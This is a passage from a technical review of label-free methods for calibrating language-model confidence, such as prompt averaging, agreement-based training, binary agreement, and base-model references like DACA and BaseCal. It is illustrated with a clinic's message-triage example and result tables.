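They used up to ten sets, which means ten prompts for each classification.

Averaging removes only the part of the bias that differs between sets. If 5% of the clinic's messages are urgent, about 90% of random pairs contain no urgent message, so whatever effect two routine companions have on the target stays in the average. The ideal may also be miscalibrated, because it is still the model's own probability and nothing makes it match the share of right answers.

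### Comparison or averaging?

The researchers tested the method on the same five Llama models and five datasets as before, with at most 500 test texts per dataset and ten runs with different random seeds. They drew the companions at random from each dataset's training texts and left out the labels. These are the averages for three of the models, as ECE / accuracy, with no demonstrations in the prompt:

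| Model | Target alone | One companion set | Ten sets averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.35 / 41% | 0.29 / 57% | 0.22 / 59% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.35 / 49% | 0.29 / 59% | 0.13 / 64% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.17 / 72% | 0.14 / 77% | 0.09 / 78% |

The paper's F1 and accuracy tables seem to swap the rows for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, so it is unclear which results belong to which model.

In all three models, averaging accounts for more than half of the fall in ECE. The comparison seems to improve the answers without lowering confidence, while averaging seems to lower it. If Llama 2 13B was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 0.84 for the target alone, 0.88 with one companion set and 0.77 with ten sets averaged. The same calculation gives a rise and then a fall for the other two models. This inference is rough, since the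 models were sometimes underconfident.

An experiment could test whether the companions matter beyond the effect of averaging by averaging ten prompts that contain no companions and differ in some other way, such as the wording of the instructions. The paper reports no such control, so its results support averaging more clearly than they support the hypothesis about isolated inputs.

The evidence is even weaker for few-shot users, because the largest gains come from prompts without demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, one companion set lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.39 for Llama 2 7B, from 0.36 to 0.24 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.19 to 0.16 for Llama 3 70B. With three demonstrations, it raised ECE from 0.36 to 0.45 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.15 to 0.17 for Llama 3 70B, and the F1 of the 7B model fell from 0.54 to 0.38. The researchers suspect that this small model cannot use demonstrations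 and companions at the same time.

They also fitted a correction on 200 labelled examples per dataset. It resembles vector scaling, but each companion set has its own weights Wⱼ and offsets bⱼ:

corrected p(y | x) = softmax( Σⱼ [Wⱼ p(y | x, set j) + bⱼ] )

Without demonstrations, F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.67 for Llama 2 7B, from 0.65 to 0.73 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.77 to 0.79 for Llama 3 70B. Calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.22 to 0.23, 0.13 to 0.20 and 0.09 to 0.17 respectively. One reason may be overfitting, since ten sets and six classes require at least 60 parameters. Another may be that the formula applies the softmax to weighted probabilities, while ordinary vector scaling uses logits. Ordinary vector scaling did well with only 100 labels at Amazon, so the poor result here is probably due to this particular fit.

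### Averaging over orders and wordings

A user can average a model's probabilities over several prompts without adding any companions. Suppose seven of ten prompts give "urgent" a probability of 0.97 for one message and the other three give it 0.10, while all ten give it 0.97 for a second message. The averages are 0.71 and 0.97. Any one of the seven prompts would assign both messages the same confidence, but the average is lower for the message whose class depends on the prompt. Averaging cannot produce a confidence above the mean confidence of the individual prompts, so it helps overconfident models and can harm underconfident ones.

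The order of the demonstrations strongly affected GPT-3's accuracy, so it is an obvious thing to vary. In 2025, Jung and colleagues proposed averaging predictions over different orders. Dhar and colleagues used this method as a baseline for few-shot classification, averaging the predictions from five random orders of the same demonstrations. The method needs no labels beyond those in the demonstrations. Dhar and colleagues' own calibrator consistently had a lower calibration error and needs one pass through the language model instead of five.

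When the prompt lists the classes as options A, B and so on, the user can reorder the options instead. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2023 as part of a method called CAPE. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) reproduced this step by averaging the probability distributions from ten random orders, with results comparable to those of the paper's own method. If token probabilities are unavailable, the user has to estimate each distribution by sampling, and 20 answers for each of ten orders come to 200 answers per text.

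With two options, averaging the log-odds from both orders cancels a preference for one letter. Suppose that without this preference the model would give a message log-odds of 0.85 for "urgent", a probability of 0.70, and that the preference adds 1.35 to whichever option is labelled A. The two orders then give log-odds of 2.20 and −0.50, which average 0.85. Averaging the probabilities, 0.90 and 0.38, gives 0.64. This also removes most of the preference for A, but it pulls the confidence towards 0.5, which is an improvement only if 0.70 was too high.

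Another option is to reword the prompt. *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* (2023) combined a model's answers to a factual question and up to 29 automatically generated paraphrases of it. Calibration improved in all four models tested, and accuracy improved in three. The effect on accuracy stabilised only at about 20 to 30 prompts. Combining answers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as it did for one question in the study. The models were small by today's standards and the task was recalling facts, so it is uncertain how many paraphrases a classifier would need.

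### Training stated confidence towards agreement

Averaging leaves the model as it is. Test-time calibration learning instead trains the model to state a confidence that matches the agreement between its own answers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, published the method in October 2026. For each unlabelled question, the model writes G responses, each with its reasoning, a final answer aᵢ and a stated confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1. The researchers used 32 responses at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The target for a response is the share of all the responses with the same answer:

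tᵢ = (1/G) Σⱼ 1{aⱼ = aᵢ}

and the reward for its stated confidence is

calibration reward = −(cᵢ − tᵢ)²

If 24 of 32 responses classify a message as urgent and 8 classify it as routine, the target confidence is 0.75 for the "urgent" responses and 0.25 for the "routine" ones. An "urgent" response with a confidence of 0.95 gets a reward of −0.04, and one with a confidence of 0.75 gets the maximum reward, 0.

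A separate reward for the answer is 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise, so training also pushes the model towards its most common answer. The method subtracts the average for the group of 32 from each reward. It applies the answer reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Combining the rewards could penalise sound reasoning for a badly chosen confidence.

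Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far this target can lead the model astray. Let s be the agreement share for a response and p* the true probability that the response is right. The method minimises the average of (c − s)², when the ideal would be to minimise the average of (c − p*)². The two averages differ by at most 2ε, where ε is the average distance |s − p*|. The proof rewrites the difference for one response as

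(c − s)² − (c − p*)² = (p* − s)(2c − s − p*)

Because c, s and p* all lie between 0 and 1, the last factor is between −2 and 2, so the difference is at most 2|s − p*|. Averaging over responses gives a bound of 2ε.

This bound is useful only if ε is small, and nobody can measure ε without labels. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer every time to one question in eight, and agreement equals the true probability on all the others. Then ε is 0.125 and the bound allows a difference of 0.25. A model that always stated a confidence of 0.5 would have an ideal loss of at most 0.25. Zhang and colleagues show that the share of samples giving a particular answer is an unbiased estimate of the model's probability for that answer. They assume but cannot prove that this probability reflects the chance of being right.

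Sampling temperature also affects the target. If a model answers directly and gives "urgent" a probability of 0.80, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produces "urgent" about 88% of the time. The clinic would then be training towards a higher confidence because of a setting unrelated to accuracy.

### Keeping the model from agreeing with itself

Training a model on its own majority answer can become circular. As the model learns to give that answer more often, the confidence target rises with the answer's share of responses. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. On four problems they show, the responses converged on a wrong answer while mean confidence rose towards 1.

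Their safeguard is a target cache, a stored table of answer shares for each question. It starts with the shares from the untrained model, and the targets come from the table and not from the latest responses. After each pass through the questions, the method updates the table:

new cache = 0.99 × old cache + 0.01 × latest shares

The researchers made 40 passes through the smallest benchmarks and 10 through the others. After 40 updates, the original shares still have a weight of 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so the cache slows the feedback considerably. It does not help when the original model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the stored target for that answer is 1 from the start.

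The method cut calibration error on every benchmark for all three base models. These are some of the results, before and after training:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 80.6% → 86.6% | 0.155 → 0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 21.7% → 30.8% | 0.753 → 0.120 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 24.1% → 26.5% | 0.735 → 0.226 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 12.8% → 15.3% | 0.822 → 0.330 |
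| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 36.9% → 50.2% | 0.451 → 0.335 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain in accuracy of 40.1%, but low starting points inflate this figure. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a rise from 1.4% to 2.4% counts as a gain of 71%. The calibration results are more convincing. Over four mathematics benchmarks, the average ECE of Qwen3-8B was 0.141 with their method, compared with 0.376 for the best other label-free method, which uses the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. Training with the correct answers lowered the ECE to 0.067.

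Using a share as the target gave a much lower ECE than using a yes-or-no target for whether the answer matched the majority. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.190 with the share and 0.751 with the yes-or-no target. The method also helped where labels from another task had failed. After calibration on labelled mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.730 on Natural Questions, and further training on the unlabelled questions lowered it to 0.290.

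The remaining errors are consistent with the weakness in the assumption. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Qwen3-8B still had a mean confidence of 0.483 after training, but its accuracy was 15.3%. The difference of 0.330 equals its ECE, so the model was still overconfident at all confidence levels. This would happen if its answers agreed more often than they were correct, but also if training was incomplete. Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident on TriviaQA, with a mean confidence of 0.169 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

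A clinic would also need a model whose parameters it can change, which rules out most commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues evaluated each model on the same questions that they had used, without labels, for training, so the study does not show how reliable the trained confidence would be on the new messages a clinic receives every day.

### Learning from two answers per question

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (April 2026) uses the same assumption with much less computation. Its method leaves the language model unchanged and needs as few as two answers to each unlabelled question. The answer that the user would act on is the anchor, and the other is a probe. S is the chance that another answer to the same question agrees with the anchor. One probe gives a 1 for agreement or a 0 for disagreement, and the expected value is S. Among many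 questions with similar confidence, the share of pairs that agree therefore estimates the average S.

The method then uses isotonic regression to fit a curve from the model's confidence to agreement. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases. Suppose 86% of pairs agree among 100 messages with a raw confidence near 0.90, but only 82% agree among 100 messages with a confidence near 0.95. The method merges the two groups and gives both a confidence of 0.84. Once the clinic has the curve, it needs only one answer for each new message.

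A second version first trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state at the end of its answer, and then fits the curve to these predictions. The researchers compared both versions on 36 combinations of nine reasoning models and five datasets. They took 1,000 questions from each dataset, used 40% for calibration and averaged over ten random splits:

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
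|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, fitted to agreement | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Small model trained on agreement, then fitted | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Share of 100 sampled answers | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Small model trained on correctness labels, then fitted | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Using two answers per question brought ECE most of the way to the level achieved with correctness labels. Fitting a curve to the token probabilities could not make them better at separating right from wrong answers, so their AUROC barely changed. Sampling 100 answers separated right from wrong far better than any other method, though few users could afford it for every text. The share of those answers that agreed was well calibrated on mathematics (ECE 0.037) but less so on question answering (ECE 0.144).

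The paper proves that the calibration error with respect to S shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6) × √(log n), where n is the number of questions. This rate is so slow that, ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 64 times as many questions. With 400 questions the expression equals about 0.9 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so the bound is of no practical use at that size, as the researchers acknowledge.

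More questions cannot remove the gap between agreement and correctness. Let Z be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let C be the corrected confidence. Then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The left side is the calibration error a clinic cares about. Adding unlabelled questions shrinks the term with S and C but does not change the last term, which is the average difference between correctness and agreement at a given confidence. The last term can be small even if the model repeats some wrong answers, as long as it also gives inconsistent answers to some questions it gets right. The errors then offset each other within the group.

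The unlabelled questions should also come from the target task. Token probabilities fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities. The small model trained on agreement did better, at 0.095.

### From reasoning to classification

Both teams tested their methods on reasoning and question answering, not few-shot classification. A few-shot classifier usually answers without reasoning first, so sampling its labels at a temperature of 1 only estimates the token probability that the clinic could have read directly. Agreement can add information if the model reasons before answering, or if each sample comes from a differently ordered prompt. A natural adaptation of the binary-agreement method would be to classify each message twice, with the demonstrations in two random orders, but this is untested.

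The limited evidence from classification is discouraging. In the test by Merdjanovska and colleagues described earlier, the share of sampled answers that agreed was slightly worse calibrated than the token probabilities.

Classification also gives errors less room to scatter. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) sets out how this limits what agreement can show. Let P* be the probability that the model gives the right answer and β the probability of the most common wrong one. Errors are diffuse at level L if

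β ≤ (1 − P*) / L

If the most common answer is wrong, its share is β, which cannot exceed 1/L. An agreement share above 1/L therefore guarantees that the most common answer is right. When the errors spread evenly over three wrong answers, L is 3 and any agreement above one third is enough. When all the errors fall on one wrong answer, L is 1 and no level of agreement is enough.

With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so L is always 1. In the paper's experiments, the questions with a wrong majority had a median L of just 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the model. For a typical question of this kind, agreement would have to exceed 67% to 75% to provide a guarantee, and a user without labels doesn't know L. L can be higher for a classifier with many classes, but only if its mistakes spread across them.

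### Consistent errors

Agreement between answers cannot reveal an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so agreement would miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

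Tan and colleagues then measured how well several confidence signals separated right answers from each kind of error, using four models and two datasets:

| Signal | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of meanings among sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

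The collapse in the top row is partly by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples did not vary. The other rows are more informative. Token probabilities and the model's judgement of its own answer also did much worse on self-consistent errors, so adding them to agreement would not easily make up for its weakness in a clinic.

These errors are common in other tests as well. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that 60% of wrong answers in a test on financial questions had a consistency of 0.80 or more, a usual cut-off for accepting an answer automatically. Of these, 77.7% were identical across every variant of the prompt. Almost half of all the wrong answers therefore never changed with the prompt, so averaging over the variants would not have changed their confidence.

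Agreement is least reliable as a sign of correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive but weak correlation between agreement and correctness, never above 0.6, in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on hard science questions. The answers with the highest agreement were right 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a Llama model, which was more accurate on the questions where its answers agreed least. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but a clinic's ambiguous messages may be hard for them in the same way.

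Consistent errors are the most damaging kind for a referral rule. Suppose the clinic's classifier gets 100 of 1,000 messages wrong and, as with the financial questions, 60% of the errors have at least 80% agreement. A rule that accepts every answer with that much agreement would let 60 errors through without a nurse's check. Any method that trains or fits confidence to agreement would also give these errors high confidence.

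A different model may not repeat the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal state. Using Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879. However, the classifier needs labels for training, and the low overlap was measured on free-form questions with many possible wrong answers. If the only classes are urgent and routine, two models that both misclassify a message always choose the same wrong class.

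## Using the base model as a reference

Agreement between a model's answers cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and post-training seems to make such mistakes more common. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how well variety among sampled answers to factual questions separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models but 0.51, barely better than chance, for their post-trained versions. If post-training damages a model's confidence estimates, the base model's may still be usable. Several label-free methods therefore use the base model's probabilities in place of labels.

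### Overconfidence from post-training

Developers train a base model by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the next token, the same loss that temperature scaling minimises. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next, so the training favours calibration. Much of post-training instead rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, and neither reward depends on accurate probabilities.

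Two studies from 2026 compared base models with their post-trained versions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each. Huang and colleagues used 22,267 factual questions with free-form answers. The base model had the lower ECE in all 11 pairs, including these:

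| Model | Test | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 30B | MMLU | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual questions | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | Factual questions | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Huang and colleagues also counted wrong answers given with at least 0.95 confidence, the kind that a referral rule lets through. Base models gave 38 to 104 such answers, while post-trained models gave 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Post-training also lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, but that explains only a small part of the increase. The newest models in both studies, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, date from 2025, so the size of the effect in 2026 models is less certain.

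Part of the effect comes from the prompt. Post-trained models usually receive text in a chat template, which marks the user's turns and the model's. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised ECE by 13.1 points on average with a plain prompt, and that the chat template added another 2.7. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the changed parameters matter more than the template, but their counts of confident errors point the other way:

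| Model | Base, few-shot prompt | Post-trained, same prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

With the plain prompt, 51% of the increase remained for Mistral, 15% for Llama and 34% for Qwen3. A clinic that uses a post-trained model may therefore get fewer confident errors by writing its demonstrations as plain text, although these tests used factual questions rather than classification.

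Researchers have proposed several causes for the part that comes from training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two. The reward models that score answers during training may give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right, and optimising for human preferences may concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of plausible alternatives. Huang and colleagues blame direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so training can widen the gap without limit. Capping the gap cut confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO.

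*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports the idea that the training objective affects calibration. It compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning, which minimises negative log-likelihood, produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

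### Fitting a temperature to the base model

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, proposed disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA). It starts from a simple idea. The user runs the base model and the post-trained model on the same unlabelled inputs, then picks the temperature T that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, averaged over the inputs:

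KL = Σⱼ pⱼ log [pⱼ / qⱼ(T)]

Here pⱼ is the base model's probability for class j, and qⱼ(T) is the post-trained model's probability for that class after dividing its logits by T. Only qⱼ depends on T, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ(T). This is the loss of ordinary temperature scaling, except that pⱼ replaces the label indicator, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

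Suppose the post-trained model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.95 for a message and the base model gives it 0.75. The log-odds are 2.94 and 1.10, so dividing the first by a temperature T of 2.94 / 1.10, or about 2.7, makes them match. The same temperature applies to every message, so a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.85 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.63. When T is fitted to many messages, it is a compromise, because the ratio between the two models' log-odds is rarely the same for all of them. Once the clinic has T, it no longer needs the base model.

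### Why disagreements push the temperature up

Now suppose the base model gives "urgent" only 0.25, so that it predicts "routine" while the post-trained model still gives "urgent" 0.95. A temperature can't change the predicted class, so the closest it can bring "urgent" to 0.25 is 0.50:

| Temperature | Post-trained probability of "urgent" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.26 |
| 2.7 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
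| 10 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Luo and colleagues state that if there are k classes and the base model gives the class the post-trained model chooses a probability below 1/k, the loss keeps falling as T rises, so the best temperature for that input is infinite. With two classes, this happens whenever the two models choose different classes.

With more classes, the result does not always hold. For example, three classes could have post-trained logits of 3, 2.9 and −5 and base probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The base model gives the post-trained model's class a probability below 1/3, but the best temperature is only about 1.6, because both models give the third class almost no probability and a high temperature would raise it. The proof checks the loss at very low and very high temperatures and assumes that it falls steadily in between. Disagreements may still raise the temperature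 in most cases, and when Luo and colleagues fitted Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on disagreements alone, its temperature rose to a very high value.

Their other result explains why this matters. Assume that the base model is perfectly calibrated and that the post-trained model's confidence has been aligned with it, so that both have the same mean confidence. That mean equals the base model's accuracy. The two models are equally accurate wherever they agree, so their overall accuracy can differ only because of the inputs on which they disagree:

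gap = share of disagreements × difference in accuracy on them

Suppose the base model calls 100 messages routine with a confidence of 0.75, and the post-trained model gives its own answer 0.95 every time:

| | Messages | Base model right | Post-trained model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models agree | 80 | 67 | 67 |
| The models disagree | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 79 |

The base model is calibrated, since its confidence is 0.75 and it is right on 75 of the 100 messages. The post-trained model is right on 79, because on the 20 messages where the two models disagree, it is right on 60% and the base model on 40%. If the post-trained model also had a confidence of 0.75, it would be underconfident by 4 points. Fitting its temperature to all 100 messages does worse. The target is the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer, which is 0.75 on the 80 agreements and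 0.25 on the 20 disagreements, or 0.65 on average. The best temperature is then 4.8, and the confidence is 14 points too low.

DACA therefore leaves out the disagreements by multiplying each input's loss by 1 if the two models predict the same class and by 0 if they don't. With only the 80 agreements, T returns to 2.7 and the confidence to 0.75, 4 points below the accuracy.

This remedy assumes that, when the two models disagree, the post-trained model is right more often than the base model's probabilities imply. Suppose the post-trained model is right on only 60 of the agreements and 5 of the disagreements. The base model is right on 75 messages, but the post-trained model is right on only 65. The fit to all the messages would then be exactly right, but DACA would leave the post-trained model overconfident by 10 points. Post-training usually improves accuracy, as it did for all six models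 on MMLU, but it lowered accuracy in all five of Huang and colleagues' pairs.

DACA also gives both groups of messages the same confidence, although in the table above the post-trained model is right on 84% of the agreements and 60% of the disagreements. A clinic able to run both models on every message might send the disagreements to the nurse, who would catch 8 of the 21 errors by checking 20 messages. *Calibration without Ground Truth* describes two simple baselines that also keep using the reference model. One keeps the post-trained model's answer but takes the reference model's probability for it as the confidence, and the other averages the two models' confidences. In the example, the first would give 0.75 to agreements and 0.25 to disagreements. This ranks the two groups correctly, but 0.25 is far below the 60% accuracy on disagreements.

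### How DACA compares with labelled data

Luo and colleagues tested DACA on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, from a medical set called MedMCQA and from MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. These are some of the results, as ECE in percentage points:

| Post-trained model | Questions | No correction | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
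| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | MMLU | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MedMCQA | 21.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MathQA | 32.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | MathQA | 15.2 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

DACA also beat averaging over reordered options, which left Gemma 3 12B with an ECE of 13.9 points on MMLU.

The comparison with the labelled baseline on MMLU is weaker than it looks. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject on its validation split, which averages about 27 questions, fewer than temperature scaling usually needs. The test sets were also small, at about 250 questions per subject. As shown earlier, even a perfectly calibrated model can have a measured ECE of about 6 points on a test of that size with ten bins. Much of the remaining 8 to 10 points may therefore be noise, and a one-point difference between methods means little.

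The MedMCQA results are stronger evidence because fitting used 30% of the data and the labelled baseline had far more labels. DACA matched that baseline for both Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B (3.5 points against 3.6 for Llama).

DACA can use a base model from another family, which makes it applicable to some models without a public base version. Luo and colleagues corrected GPT-4o on MedMCQA with three small base models:

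| Reference model | Its own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.4 | 7.0 |

Without correction, GPT-4o's ECE was 21.2 points. The better-calibrated reference models gave better results, but reducing the reference model's own ECE from 9.5 to 4.4 points lowered GPT-4o's by only one point.

The results were poorer on TruthfulQA, where Luo and colleagues asked each model whether its own answer was correct and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". DACA cut the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B from 31.0 points to 5.2, but the corrected confidences were slightly worse than always giving 0.5, with a Brier score of 0.252 versus 0.25 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.698 versus 0.693. The temperature had lowered nearly every confidence to about 0.5. This reduces ECE when the model is right about half the time, but it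 leaves a nurse with no useful way to sort by confidence. After correction, none of the six models beat a constant 0.5, and three still had an ECE of 17 to 25 points.

### Taking confidence straight from the base model

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) proposes using the base model's own probabilities instead of a fitted temperature. The method has two forms.

In the re-evaluation form, the post-trained model writes an answer of n tokens. The user gives the base model the same prompt and answer, and averages the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens:

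c = (1/n) Σₜ P_base(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

The post-trained model still chooses the answer, and the base model supplies only the confidence. This takes an extra run of the base model for each input.

Averaging token probabilities can overstate the base model's confidence in labels with several tokens. Suppose a label has three tokens, and the base model gives the first a probability of 0.4 and each of the others a probability near 1, given the tokens before it. The average is about 0.8, but the probability of the whole label is about 0.4. A clinic that adapts the method should multiply each label's token probabilities and normalise the results over its classes.

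The projection form avoids the extra run. Just before a language model computes its logits, it has a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the final hidden state, and the output layer turns this list into logits. BaseCal collects hidden states from both models on the same questions and answers, and fits a linear map from the post-trained model's states, h_post, to the base model's:

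h_base ≈ W × h_post + b

It picks W and b to minimise the squared difference, using up to 10,000 unlabelled questions. For a new input, the post-trained model runs as usual, the map converts its hidden states, and the base model's output layer turns them into probabilities. The extra computation is negligible.

Tan and colleagues tested both forms with three post-trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU and four sets of free-form questions. The average ECE was 0.164 with re-evaluation and 0.186 with projection. These are 42.9% and 35.3% lower than the 0.287 of stated confidence, the baseline with which the averages were compared. These are some of the ECEs:

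| Model and questions | No correction | Re-evaluation | Projection | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Olmo 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SQuAD | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

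For all three models, re-evaluation left two to five times as much calibration error as labelled temperature scaling on Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD. An ECE of 0.25 or 0.32 is far better than no correction, but still too high for a referral rule. Labelled temperature scaling did badly on MMLU for two of the models, probably because MMLU's large training split comes from other question sets rather than the target task.

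DACA works only when both models choose from the same fixed options, so Tan and colleagues could compare it with BaseCal only on MMLU. DACA's average ECE there was 0.058, the same as for BaseCal's projection form, while BaseCal's re-evaluation form reached 0.041. So for a classifier, most of BaseCal's advantage over DACA depends on running the base model for every input.

The projection form also has settings, such as the loss function, that a user cannot check without labels. When the researchers replaced the squared difference with a loss that compares only the direction of the hidden states, ECE on MMLU fell to 0.02–0.04 across the three models, but ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.03–0.14 to 0.50–0.61. With the original loss, training the map on one set of questions and using it on another barely changed ECE, while doing the same with temperatures fitted on labels raised it by about 9 points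 on average.

### When the base model is a poor reference

Many users cannot get the base model. OpenAI offered no base version of GPT-4o mini when Cruz and colleagues tested it, and *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Microsoft withheld the base version of Phi-4 over safety concerns. DACA can borrow a base model from another family, but it also needs the post-trained model's probabilities, which several of the strongest commercial models do not return. Estimating them by sampling helps only in part, because if all 20 sampled answers are "urgent", the estimated probability is 1 and no temperature can lower it. BaseCal's projection form also needs the post-trained model's hidden states, so it cannot be used with models that are available only through a company's interface.

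The base model can also be poorly calibrated on the task itself. In the census test, every base model had an ECE of at least 0.14 with the letter probabilities, and two of the eight, Mixtral 8x7B and Yi 34B, were worse calibrated than their post-trained versions. Suppose a clinic's base model, like those, gives scores close to 0.5, so its confidence in "urgent" or "routine" is 0.55 when the post-trained model's is 0.95. DACA then sets T to about 14.7. A message that the post-trained model calls routine with a confidence of 0.99 drops to 0.58, so the nurse has to check it. Nearly every message would go to her, which is safer than overconfidence but means the classifier saves her little work.

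Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested models on a real classification task, sorting 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 classes without demonstrations. Post-training worsened calibration in five of eight pairs of base and post-trained models and improved it in three. For Qwen2.5 7B it cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.066, so aligning the post-trained model with its base model would probably have made calibration worse. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.396, compared with 0.07 in the MMLU test above. These figures are approximate because the researchers used the probability of the whole generated text without normalising over the 60 classes. This could make a base model look worse if it spreads its probability over other wordings.

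Reasoning models are another difficult case. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* measured the base model's confidence in answers from five Qwen3 reasoning models. This confidence did worse than agreement between sampled answers for every model and dataset. One likely reason is that the answers follow long chains of reasoning, which are unlike the text a base model learned to predict. This matters less for a few-shot classifier that gives its label without reasoning first.

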